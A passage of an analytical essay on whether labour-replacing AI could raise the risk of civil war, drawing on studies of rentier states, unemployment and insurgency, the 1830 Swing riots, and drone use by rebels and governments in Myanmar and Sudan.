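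Whether it succeeds makes a big difference to the risk of rebellion. Drago and Laine mostly describe a rich government with little reason to spend money on its people. In the joining condition, neglect would raise G and the loss of work would lower w, but the government could afford enough police and soldiers to raise r as well. Irwin and colleagues also warn of fiscal crises, in which governments lose taxes on work and fail to replace them. G would still rise and w would still fall, but r would fall too because the state could no longer pay its forces. A state in this position is much closer to the weak and poor states where civil wars have usually begun.

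Neither version describes the present. Company taxes provide only a little over a tenth of tax revenue in the average rich country, and most governments still depend heavily on workers.

### Would the rents last?

The intelligence curse depends on a few companies or governments receiving most of the income from AI, which competition could prevent. If many companies sell equally good AI, each has to cut its prices until they barely cover costs. The rent disappears, and users get cheaper goods and services. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers a scenario in which AI concentrates economic power in the United States and China, but accepts that this depends on how easily other companies can catch up with the leaders.

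However, competition between developers might only shift the rent to the owners of advanced chips, electricity or suitable land, if those remained scarce while models became cheap. Competition also doesn't preserve wages, since cheaper AI gives employers more reason to replace people. Competition is therefore a good objection to the claim that AI will create a huge prize, but a much weaker one to the claim that governments will depend less on workers.

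### Do governments buy peace?

For civil war, a better objection comes from rentier states, which live mainly on resource rents rather than taxes. Many of the richest ones are peaceful. Collier and Hoeffler's estimates implied that the risk of war fell again at very high levels of commodity exports, though that result was fragile. Basedau and Lay (2009), in *Resource Curse or Rentier Peace?*, found that among countries that depend on oil, those with more of it per person had less civil war. These countries combined generous public spending with large security forces and, often, protection from foreign allies.

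Not all rulers of resource-rich states shared the wealth. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per person in the two decades to 2014, and both had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the wealth when they face a serious threat of revolt, as Oman did during a long rebellion in its Dhofar region in the 1960s and 1970s.

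This comparison supports part of the intelligence curse argument. Rents allow a ruler to neglect the public but do not cause the neglect, and a ruler who has nothing to fear from the public may neglect it. Drago and Laine add that AI could remove that fear by making revolts easy to detect and defeat. A later section examines whether AI would give governments that advantage.

The comparison also shows that neglect does not necessarily lead to war. Equatorial Guinea has had coup attempts since its oil boom began in the 1990s, but no large civil war. Most of its oil is offshore, so its experience fits Andersen and colleagues' findings. An AI-funded government that treated its people badly might similarly cause widespread grievance but leave people little opportunity to act on it. This would be a terrible outcome even though it would not be counted as a civil war.

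### What if the income goes abroad?

Most countries are unlikely to become AI rentier states, because the companies and their data centres are elsewhere. Irwin and colleagues point out that a handful of rich countries have most of the advanced chips and nearly all the leading developers. Multinational technology companies can also shift profits to places with low taxes, so even a country with many of their customers may collect little tax from them.

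A hypothetical company in a poor country runs call centres for foreign clients. It employs 1,000 people at $5,000 a year, and the government takes 20% of their wages, or $1 million. The foreign clients then replace the company with an AI service from abroad. The workers lose $5 million in wages, the government loses its $1 million, and neither has any claim on the AI company's profits. The government also loses sales taxes on whatever the workers used to buy. If this happened across many industries, the country would have more people looking for work and less money for benefits or police.

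This would create little new wealth for rebels to seize, and a poorer treasury would tempt them less. But low incomes and weak states were the greater danger in past civil wars, and losing revenue abroad could make both worse. Existing mines would also become relatively more attractive. A young man near Rubaya with no other work may accept worse terms from whoever controls the coltan, even if its price doesn't rise.

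How much a country loses depends partly on tax rules. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax" on the use of AI models, which governments would collect where the customer is, regardless of where the data centre is. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process.) That would give countries without AI companies some revenue. But the proposal covers only final consumption and exempts AI that one business sells to another, to avoid discouraging investment. It would therefore raise nothing when a local factory bought foreign AI to replace its office staff. It also wouldn't help the country in the call-centre example, because the customers who now use AI instead are also abroad.

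## Would falling demand for labour make people readier to fight?

Falling demand for labour would probably make some people readier to fight, but higher unemployment does not always mean more violence. In Liberia, former fighters who got better farm work became less interested in becoming mercenaries. In Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines, however, insurgents attacked less in places and periods with higher unemployment. Losing work lowers the earnings a person would give up to join a rebellion, but it can also affect who informs on rebels and whom people blame.

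### Better work for former fighters

*Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (Blattman and Annan, 2016) reports the most direct test, an experiment in Liberia with more than 1,000 men, mostly former fighters, who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. A programme offered some of them farm training, counselling, and tools and supplies to start farming.

Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had accepted the offer were doing more farm work, earning more from it and spending fewer hours on illicit work. They were also less interested in fighting as mercenaries in a nearby war. This is useful evidence about opportunity cost because a mercenary in a foreign war usually has little grievance against the government there. But interest in fighting does not always lead to enlistment, and former fighters may respond differently from people who have never fought.

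Training without supplies seemed to have little effect. Men who did not receive their supplies and expected a cash payment later instead reduced their illicit and mercenary activities the most, apparently because they didn't want to risk losing the payment. So w in the joining condition, the earnings a person gives up by joining, should include expected future income. If people expect AI to make their trade worthless, their w may fall before they lose their jobs.

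### Why unemployment can go with less violence

*Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2009) compared unemployment with violence in districts of Afghanistan and Iraq and provinces of the Philippines. For Iraq, it used records of 148,546 attacks on coalition and Iraqi government targets, and unemployment surveys of 99 districts in three separate quarters. It tested whether attacks in a district rose when unemployment there did, after allowing for changes that affected the whole country.

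Attacks instead fell as unemployment rose, and the pattern was similar in all three countries. The evidence was strongest for the Philippines and weakest for Afghanistan, where the one-tailed p-value was 0.08. Unemployment had no significant relationship with insurgent attacks that killed civilians.

One way they combine the three results is by multiplying the p-values, which exaggerates the strength of the evidence. Three p-values of 0.5 would be no evidence at all, yet their product is 0.125. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent tests, gives a p-value of about 0.0006 from their figures, so the conclusion still holds. It also holds under a separate test that allows for the three results being related, as they could be because the United States was heavily involved in all three conflicts.

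The size of the effect is less believable. The paper reports that a rise in Iraqi unemployment from 10% to 11% went with a fall in attacks equal to about three times the average rate. That would leave an average district with fewer than zero attacks, so the units are probably wrong.

Berman and colleagues consider several explanations for the pattern:

- **Cheaper information.** Armies and police often pay for tips about insurgents, and people who have lost their income may accept less. If the price of a tip falls from $100 to $50, a budget of $10,000 buys 200 tips instead of 100.
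- **Security measures.** Checkpoints, curfews and blast walls can stop attacks, but they also stop people getting to work and goods getting to market.
- **Predation.** The rapacity effect could make busier places more violent.

They calculated the share of insurgent attacks that killed no civilians. Insurgents usually want to avoid such deaths, because angry civilians may inform on them. In densely populated parts of Iraq, higher unemployment went with a lower share of these "precise" attacks. One possible reason is that insurgents under pressure switched from bombs set off by someone watching the target to bombs with automatic triggers. The result fits the first two explanations but cannot distinguish between them.

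The best-known security measures in Iraq came with the American troop "surge" in Baghdad in 2007, too late to explain why unemployment and attacks were already moving in opposite directions there in 2004 and 2005. Earlier checkpoints could still have contributed to this pattern.

Cheaper information would raise r, the expected harm from joining. Suppose a person's w falls from 100 to 80 because jobs are scarce, while r rises from 40 to 70 because more neighbours are willing to inform. Joining used to require a combined material gain and grievance of more than 140, and now it requires more than 150, so unemployment has made this person less likely to rebel.

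The study counts attacks, so it does not rule out that unemployment makes people more willing to join. An insurgency that already has all the recruits it can use may not attack more often when more people volunteer. These were also established insurgencies whose opponents had money for informants. If AI reduced both wages and tax revenue, as in the call-centre example in the previous section, the government might be unable to buy information even though lower wages had made it cheaper.

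### India's job guarantee

Evidence from India also seems contradictory. A law passed in 2005 guarantees every rural household 100 days of manual public work a year at the minimum wage. The government introduced the scheme in stages from 2006, giving priority to poorer districts. Many of these were strongholds of the Naxalites, Maoist rebels who have fought the Indian state since 1967.

According to Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary* of a study published in 2020, a poor monsoon reduced farm wages before the scheme, and more violence followed. Once the scheme was in place, wages no longer fell when the rains were poor, and the overall link between rainfall and violence disappeared. People used the scheme as insurance, with participation rising by about 0.46% for every 1% drop in rainfall. Fetzer told SabrangIndia that conflict fell by up to 50% in the districts that depended most on the monsoon.

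Khanna and Zimmermann found in *Guns and butter?* that the same scheme increased violence in its first year. They compared districts that were just poor enough to receive it early with districts that narrowly missed out. They estimated that the scheme led to about 368 more incidents and 914 more deaths over the following year. The police started more of the attacks, and most of the additional casualties were insurgents. They also reported in *Fighting Maoist violence with promises* that the police captured more Maoists.

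The scheme worked badly at first, so not many households could have become much richer in those months. Khanna and Zimmermann suggest that the promise of help made villagers more willing to inform on the rebels. The police then attacked more often, and the rebels killed more civilians, perhaps in retaliation. Khanna and Zimmermann can't rule out that both sides were fighting over money they expected the scheme to bring.

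Timing may explain most of the disagreement with Fetzer. If better information helps the police defeat the rebels, violence should rise at first and fall later. Khanna and Zimmermann cite another study that found a long-term fall in Maoist violence, mainly in Andhra Pradesh, a state that ran the scheme relatively well.

The Indian evidence also complicates the idea that poverty makes information cheaper. Villagers may inform because they need money, or because they have started to trust the government. Khanna and Zimmermann cite research by Oliver Vanden Eynde showing that Maoists attacked more civilians after poor rains. The rebels may have been trying to stop hungry villagers from becoming paid informers. The job guarantee may therefore have reduced violence partly because fewer villagers needed to sell information, and partly because fewer wanted to join the rebels.

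### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

The studies above are about jobs in general. Some of the best evidence on machines that replace workers comes from nineteenth-century England. Threshing grain by hand, to separate it from its husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive.

The Swing riots, named after their mythical leader, Captain Swing, broke out in Kent in August 1830 and spread across 45 counties. In more than 3,000 incidents, people set fires, looted, broke machines and attacked the authorities.

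In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched 118,758 newspaper issues for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines and added machines recorded in farming surveys. Among the 9,674 parishes they compared, riots occurred in 26.1% of those with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil to predict where farmers would buy machines. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and wheat was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none, and far fewer riots. Before 1830, heavy soil made no clear difference to unrest. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots.

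The soil method implies that each machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simpler comparison. The larger figure is probably too high, because most machines went unrecorded. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had a machine mentioned in earlier advertisements. If about one machine in nine was recorded everywhere, 6.5 riots per recorded machine would mean about 0.7 per actual machine. Part of the link between machines and riots is also automatic, since rioters could break machines only in places that had them.

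The link between machines and riots seemed to be weaker where other jobs were available nearby. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing centres, it was only a third as strong as in the rest. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which poor families used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive, because they couldn't use the soil method for them.

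The riots did not become a civil war. The labourers had no rebel army, and the government sent troops and passed 252 death sentences. Machines had been spreading quickly since about 1810, but unrest on this scale came some twenty years later, after a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Replacing workers with machines can cause violence, but the violence may depend on other events and may not grow into a rebellion.

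### Do people exposed to automation protest more today?

In rich democracies, workers whose jobs are easier to automate seem to protest slightly less than others. *Engaged Robots, and Disengaged Workers* (González-Rostani, 2022) used surveys from 23 European countries between 2002 and 2018 and found that these workers were about 7 percentage points less likely to feel close to a political party, 6 points less likely to vote and 2 points less likely to protest. The differences were smaller among people with higher incomes and in countries where more workers belonged to unions.

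The comparison doesn't prove that automation caused the difference, because people in routine jobs may have been less interested in politics anyway. The AlphaGalileo release *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* reports that people who believe AI destroys jobs are less satisfied with democracy and less politically active. The researchers also ran experiments in the UK, and the release describes the relationship as causal.

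The speed and scale of job losses may help explain why English labourers rioted while workers today withdraw. González-Rostani draws on earlier research that distinguishes long-standing disadvantage, which discourages protest, from recent loss, which encourages it. Caprettini and Voth point out that threshing machines took away the main winter income of a large part of the rural workforce, while recent technologies have replaced smaller groups more gradually. Labour-replacing AI might be more like the threshing machine, especially if it eliminated many jobs in one region within a few years.

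Workers also need some way to organise. Agnolin found that union membership fell in European regions more exposed to automation, mainly because employment moved away from unionised industries. A factory closure can therefore give people a reason to protest while breaking up the group that would have organised the protest.

Workers who withdraw from politics may still be discontented. The published version of Gonzalez-Rostani's paper describes disengaged workers as potential supporters of radical right parties. But voting for such a party is very different from joining an armed group, and these countries have strong police forces and few armed groups to join. So the findings are a poor guide to what workers would do in a country that already has an insurgency.

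### What has automation done to jobs in poorer countries?

Today's AI affects a smaller share of jobs in poor countries than in rich ones. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), a study for the International Labour Organization, estimates that 11% of workers in low-income countries are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, compared with 34% in high-income countries. Exposure means that AI could do some of the tasks, so these figures are not estimates of job losses. Many of the other workers in low-income countries have farm or informal jobs that involve little computer work.

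Call centres and other outsourced office services are an important exception. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. An AI tool that suggested replies helped them solve about 15% more problems per hour on average, and inexperienced workers gained the most.

With the tool, a company would need about 13% fewer agents to handle the same number of customer problems, but it might hire more if lower costs attracted enough new business. The tool also dates from 2020 and 2021 and only advised human agents, while newer AI can handle many conversations by itself. The study is therefore weak evidence of how many call-centre jobs will survive.

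Robots have sometimes increased manufacturing employment. Calì and Presidente (2021), in *Automation and Manufacturing Performance in a Developing Country*, found that robots raised both productivity and employment in Indonesian factories between 2008 and 2015. They argue that the first robots in a lightly automated industry bring especially large productivity gains, so factories can expand enough to need more workers.

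But the new jobs may not go to the people who lost the old ones. The World Bank's *Future Jobs* (2025) estimates that between 2018 and 2022, robots created about 2 million jobs for skilled workers in five Southeast Asian countries and displaced about 1.4 million low-skilled workers. Total employment rose, but w fell mostly for people with fewer alternatives.

Robots can also take jobs in a country that doesn't use them. *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) found that robots in the United States reduced employment in Mexican areas that exported competing goods. AI in a rich country could similarly replace foreign office workers, like the call-centre staff in the earlier example.

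Call-centre staff are mostly educated people in cities, but their job losses could affect villages. Some would look for informal work, pushing down informal wages, and others would send less money to relatives. How much this would lower a likely recruit's wage is unknown.

### Lower wages or a new grievance?

Losing work lowers w automatically, but it adds to grievance (G) only if people see the loss as unjust. For G to help a rebellion, the rebels must also seem likely to punish or replace whoever is to blame. Voters can misjudge why the economy is changing and blame other factors, according to a review by Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer summarised in IFOW's *Automation, digitalisation and artificial intelligence in the workplace*. If workers replaced by AI blamed a minority or immigrants, the result might be violence between groups instead of a rebellion against the government.

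Small changes in w and G can also lead someone to join when neither change would be enough alone. The person from the first section has L = 90, G = 30, w = 100 and r = 40. If only w changes, falling to 85, the gain from joining is 120 and the cost is 125, so the person stays home. If only G changes, rising to 50, the gain and the cost are both 140, and the person still stays home. With both changes, the gain is 140 and the cost is 125, so the person joins. This decision can't be attributed to greed, grievance or opportunity alone.

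Researchers could still learn which matters more by looking for cases where the two explanations predict different results.

| Comparison | If lower earnings matter most | If grievance matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Equal income losses from drought and from automation | Similar recruitment | More recruitment after whichever loss people blame on the government |
| Rebels and pro-government militias recruiting in the same area | Both find it easier | Mainly the rebels find it easier |
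| Displaced workers who quickly find equally paid work | Little change in willingness to join | More willing to join than before |

There is already some evidence on the second comparison. In *Who Fights?* (2008), Humphreys and Weinstein surveyed former fighters and civilians in Sierra Leone. Poverty and lack of education predicted joining both the rebels and the militias that defended the government. This is hard to explain if poor people joined mainly out of anger at the state. The same characteristics also predicted forced recruitment, so coercion may explain part of the pattern. In Colombia, too, both guerrillas and their paramilitary enemies carried out more attacks after coffee prices fell.

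The ideal data for studying AI's effect would follow individual workers from before they lost their jobs, recording their later earnings, whom they blamed and whether they joined or helped an armed group. Such data would be difficult to collect in a war zone. Berman and colleagues needed only district or provincial averages, yet they describe the lack of detailed unemployment figures as the main limit on their analysis in all three countries.

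### Are displaced graduates likelier rebels?

AI can already do many office tasks, so it may threaten educated workers before it threatens farm workers. Peter Turchin argues in *End Times* (2023) that societies become unstable when they have many more ambitious, educated people than positions for them. On this view, frustrated lawyers and officials are dangerous because they have the skills to organise everyone else.

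Early signs suggest that AI reduces openings for young professionals, at least in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly.

Some militant groups have unusually educated members. Krueger and Malečková (2003), in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, found that 47% of 129 dead fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had at least secondary education, compared with 38% of Lebanese people of a similar age. The fighters were also slightly less likely to have been poor. Gambetta and Hertog (2016), in *Engineers of Jihad*, found far more engineers among violent Islamists than engineers' share of graduates would suggest.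 The pattern was weaker in Saudi Arabia, where engineers had better job prospects, which supports the idea that blocked careers contribute to militancy.

But a militant group that has more volunteers than it needs can choose the most capable. Its members may then be well educated even if educated people are no more willing to join than others. Small clandestine groups also need different skills from rebel armies that have to hold territory.

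Evidence from larger rebellions suggests the opposite, that people are readier to fight when w is low. Collier and Hoeffler found that countries with more boys in secondary school had a lower risk of civil war. In Sierra Leone, less educated people were more likely to fight. More schooling usually raises w, but it may also be a sign that a country is richer or better run.

Displaced graduates don't necessarily have a low w either. Suppose an office worker earning $600 a month loses the job and starts driving a taxi for $250, while a farm labourer nearby earns $120. The office worker has lost far more income but would still give up about twice as much as the labourer by joining a rebel group. A large loss may make people angrier, but their opportunity cost depends on what they can earn now. The argument about displaced elites is therefore mainly about grievance and organisation, not cheap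 recruits.

The argument that falling demand for labour would make people readier to fight is most convincing when applied to rebel leaders. A rebellion needs a few people who can write, plan, raise money and negotiate, and AI could give more such people a reason to oppose the government by leaving them unemployed. They would still need fighters, weapons and somewhere to hide. Where most people have tolerable work and the police are effective, unemployed graduates seem more likely to protest, emigrate or found a political party than to start a civil war.

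### Could payments replace lost wages?

If labour-replacing AI eliminated most paid work, governments might give people cash instead. The payments would count towards w, the income a person gives up by joining a rebellion, only if rebels stopped receiving them.

Suppose AI reduces the wage of the person in the earlier example from 100 to zero, and the government pays everyone 100. If rebels keep receiving the money, w is zero and the person joins, because 120 is more than the remaining cost of 40. If joining means losing the payment, w is 100 again and the person stays home. Even if rebels keep it, the payment could reduce violence by making people less desperate for loot, which would lower L, or less angry at the government, which would lower G.

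The programmes in Liberia and India both gave people something to lose by fighting, because the Liberian men were waiting for money and the Indian villagers had to turn up for work. Evidence from the Philippines suggests that payments can also help when they depend less on staying out of the fighting. *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence* (Crost, Felter and Johnston, 2016) studied a programme that paid poor families if their children attended school and had health checks. The villages that the government randomly chose to go first had fewer conflict incidents over the first nine months than villages still waiting, and insurgents had less influence there. A young man who joined the rebels would not necessarily have cost his family the payment, so the programme may have worked more by building support for the government than by giving him something to lose.

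Aid can also provoke fighting, as it did in the first year of India's scheme. Khanna and Zimmermann cite research in which infrastructure projects and food aid increased violence. Rebels may steal the goods or attack a project that threatens their support. Digital payments to individuals would be harder to steal in bulk than sacks of grain, though armed groups could still extort money from the recipients.

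Payments would also give the government a new kind of power. If most people depended on them, officials could stop paying suspected rebels, which would discourage people from joining a rebellion. But officials could also cut off a whole ethnic group or region, and its members would then have both a serious grievance and less to lose by rebelling.

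## Would AI favour governments or rebels?

AI will probably strengthen governments that control their territory, and may weaken those that don't. In Myanmar, cheap drones gave rebels an early advantage, but the government, which has money and foreign allies, has since won some of it back. AI that could replace soldiers would matter more, because power would go to whoever commands the machines, and that person is more likely to be inside the government than leading a rebellion against it.

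### Relative strength

Under the feasibility hypothesis, the feasibility of rebellion depends on the gap in strength between government and rebels, so a technology that both can obtain may make rebellion easier or harder, or make no difference.

Suppose rebels need 1,000 fighters to survive against a certain government, and each fighter costs $1,000 a year, for a total of $1 million a year. A new technology then makes each fighter twice as effective but raises the annual cost per fighter to $1,400. If only the rebels have it, they can survive with 500 fighters and $700,000 a year. If the government later adopts it too and becomes three times as effective as before, the rebels need 1,500 fighters and $2.1 million a year.

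The smaller army would also depend less on general conditions in the country. It could consist of the 500 people who are angriest or best paid, so its survival would depend less on the average wage and more on money for equipment.

Weapons alone don't make a rebellion feasible if the government has much better ones. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a paper on automation and democracy, cites the example of Libya, where people owned 15.5 guns per 100 residents in 2007 but still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Cheap drones matter because they give rebels a little of the air power that only states used to have.

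### How Myanmar's rebels gained and lost a lead

Myanmar's war has followed a similar sequence to the example above. The army seized power in February 2021, and hundreds of armed groups now fight it, some of them decades old and others new since the coup. According to ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025), the resistance first used an armed drone in December 2021. By mid-2025, ACLED, an organisation that records political violence worldwide, had counted more than 2,100 drone attacks by the resistance and about 570 by the military. (It classes drone strikes during ground fighting as battles, so both figures are too low.)

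The newer groups had no aircraft and few heavy weapons, so they adapted commercial drones. In late 2023, drones helped an alliance of rebel armies capture much of northern Shan State. Elsewhere, rebels took the town of Shadaw without a firefight.

The military then caught up. It obtained training from China and Russia, formed its own drone unit and began jamming drones around almost all its major bases. It also asked China to stop exports of parts to the rebels. The price of one type of farm drone rose from $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250 by 2025, partly because of border closures and the falling value of Myanmar's currency. One small group went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jamming.

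The rebels therefore kept a clear lead for about three years. Since then, neither side has had sole control of the air. In September 2026, the main pro-democracy group said its drones had hit an air base beside Mandalay's international airport, and the airport had to close (Rising, *Myanmar resistance group says it hit a military air base*, 2026). That month, Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* described one of the strongest ethnic armies bringing down drones that the military was using to supply a besieged base.

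This is good evidence that a technology can help each side in turn, but weak evidence about how wars start, because people in Myanmar took up arms after the army had crushed peaceful protests and before they had drones. Success there might encourage people elsewhere to think they could also survive against an army, but nobody has tested this.

### Why foreign suppliers matter in Sudan

War broke out in Sudan in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that had shared power with the army. At first the army dominated the air. In 2025 the RSF obtained more long-range drones and attacked places as far from its base as Port Sudan, and the army moved some aircraft to Eritrea, according to ACLED's *Fighting moves to Kordofan as Sudan’s east–west divide solidifies* (2025).

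ACLED's *How do escalating tensions in the Middle East affect the Sudan conflict?* (2026) counts 515 drone strikes in 2025, which killed at least 2,670 people. Strikes rose 81% from 2024, while deaths rose nearly 600%. By these figures, the average strike killed about five people in 2025, compared with one or two the year before.

Civilians have suffered most of the consequences. The UN documented the killing of more than 2,230 civilians in the war between January and October 2026 (allAfrica, *Drones The Major Cause of Sudan's Civilian Deaths in 2026, Says UN*, 2026). Drones killed more than 1,630 of them (Bernacchi, *Drone Strikes Killed More Than 1,630 Civilians in Sudan*, 2026).

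However, drones have not brought either side close to victory. Al-Monitor's *RSF turns to drones, new fronts as Sudan battlefield pressure grows* (2026) interprets the RSF's attacks partly as a sign of weakness, because the group has limited supply lines and struggles to mount ground offensives outside its strongholds. Even so, in just over two weeks in October and November 2026, 29 strikes that the UN attributes to the RSF hit power and fuel sites in 11 states. If drones mainly let the weaker side keep fighting, they will make civil wars longer and more destructive, but not necessarily more common.

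Both sides in Sudan's war get much of their equipment from abroad. ACLED names Egypt, Russia, Iran and Turkey as suppliers of drone technology to the army, and the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming the RSF, as the RSF's supplier. ACLED expects the RSF to weaken if it loses that support. French protection seems to have deterred rebellions in Africa, but outside powers in Sudan have kept both sides fighting. AI equipment that armed groups cannot make themselves would give foreign sponsors similar influence.

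### What has spread so far is skill, not AI

Drones have spread quickly among armed groups. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) found that 469 non-state groups had used them in attacks at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. But more than 90% of non-state drone attacks were in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025).

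Elsewhere, insurgents' use of drones is rising fast from a low level. They made nearly 60 drone attacks in Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, which the US military publishes. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, and the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist group from the country's north, carried out more than half of them. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) gives a higher figure for JNIM alone, more than 100 incidents in three years.

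Counts for the same country can also differ a lot. In Colombia, ACLED recorded 1 drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The defence ministry recorded none, 61 and 333, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). Both series rise steeply, but the totals are uncertain.

Mexican drug cartels went through the same change earlier. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures of 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartels fight mainly for profit and rarely try to replace the government, so this was not a rebellion, but it shows how quickly an organisation with plenty of money can adopt a new weapon.

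Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn about drones, but the reports came after most of this growth, so this training can't explain it. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that what has spread so far is human skill rather than AI. People who have used equipment in a war know how to make it work when an enemy is trying to stop them, and downloading software doesn't provide that experience.

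Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Syrian rebel group that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. But the group had been making its own drones since 2019, and according to the same reporting, the outside equipment and expertise made only a modest difference. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar to commercial parts, public information and networks of people who share what they know, none of which requires AI.

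Armed groups have started to use AI for more ordinary work. Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* quotes an analyst who says that groups in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, use a freely available language model offline to produce training material, images and press releases. Kempkey and colleagues cite a September 2025 review of terrorists' use of generative AI, which found no public case where it gave a group an ability that would have been hard to get otherwise. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the review describes slow adoption rather than a limit on what AI could do for such groups.

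### Could AI help rebels raise money and work together?

AI could affect rebel finance through online fraud. In 2023 the UN Human Rights Office estimated that criminals might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and forcing them to run online scams. In May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned the Karen National Army, a militia with ties to Myanmar's military, for its part in this business. The militia provides land and protection for the scam compounds, so it earns a rent from controlling territory.

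AI can already write and translate the messages that many of these captives have to send. At first this might make each compound more profitable and let the militia charge more. But if fraudsters no longer needed thousands of workers in guarded buildings, they could operate from an ordinary office in another country and stop paying the militia. AI could therefore increase the income from fraud while reducing the share that goes to groups that hold territory.

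AI might also help separate groups work together. Kempkey and colleagues point out that Iran spent four decades building its network of allied armed groups through training, weapons and money. They suggest that AI could speed this up by handling routine messages and logistics, but they are less confident in this than in their other arguments about terrorism because it has no precedent.

Sudan is a reason for doubt. The RSF's political alliance agreed on a charter that called for a single army, but two of its members ruled out merging their fighters with the RSF's. They had no history of cooperation and no common ideology. Neither could have learned from better planning software whether the RSF would share power after a victory. AI could help more where allies already trust each other and mainly lack staff, translators or shared information about the battlefield.

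### Could AI persuade people to join?

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found in experiments that AI was more persuasive in conversation than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more relevant to rebels because it involved giving something up, not just stating an opinion. A movement with supporters abroad might use AI to raise more money from them.

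Covert persuasion was much less effective. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people. Over eight weeks, a chatbot that quietly argued against their views on an economic policy moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. On this evidence, a rebel group would gain little by slipping propaganda into people's everyday use of AI. It would do better with people willing to talk about its cause, many of whom may already be sympathetic.

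Neither experiment tested whether AI can persuade anyone to fight. Joining a rebellion can get a person killed, a risk they don't take by changing their mind about an economic policy. A chatbot would have to raise G from 30 to more than 50, and keep it there until the person acted, for the person in the first section's example to join at the original wage.

Recruits also need to trust their recruiter, who could be a police informer. They have more reason to trust a cousin who has already joined than an anonymous account. AI might still help a group find interested people and answer their questions, so that human recruiters can spend their time on the most likely candidates. Persuasion matters less where groups force people to join, as M23 does in Congo.

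Governments can use persuasive AI too. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. A government could try to use chatbots to talk people out of joining a rebellion or persuade rebels to surrender. But people with a serious grievance have good reason to distrust a government chatbot, and findings about false beliefs may not apply to complaints that are true.

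### Do digital systems make weak states stronger?

Field experiments suggest that fairly simple technology can help a poor government work better if officials use it well. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) studied smartcards that used fingerprints to identify people collecting pensions or wages from India's job guarantee. The government of Andhra Pradesh introduced the cards in a random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. Workers with access to the system received their wages faster and more predictably, and less of the money went missing before it reached them. The time workers saved was worth about as much as the system cost.

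A stricter identity check in the state of Jharkhand had worse results. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), by the same researchers, found that fingerprint checks for food rations did not reduce theft by themselves, but cut the value of rations by about 10% for people who had not previously linked an identity number to their account. A government that installs a modern system can therefore create a new grievance, especially if the people who lose rations belong mostly to one group.

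Technology has also helped with tax collection. *Technology and Tax Capacity* (Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) studied a Ghanaian municipality where some collectors were given tablets that helped them find properties and track payments. These collectors delivered 27% more bills and brought in 103% more revenue than the others. *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption* (Okunogbe and Pouliquen, 2022) found that electronic filing in Tajikistan did not change the average amount that firms paid. But payments doubled among firms that had probably been evading tax, and fell among the rest, apparently because officials could no longer demand too much from them. This fairer treatment might reduce grievance, even though it did not raise revenue.

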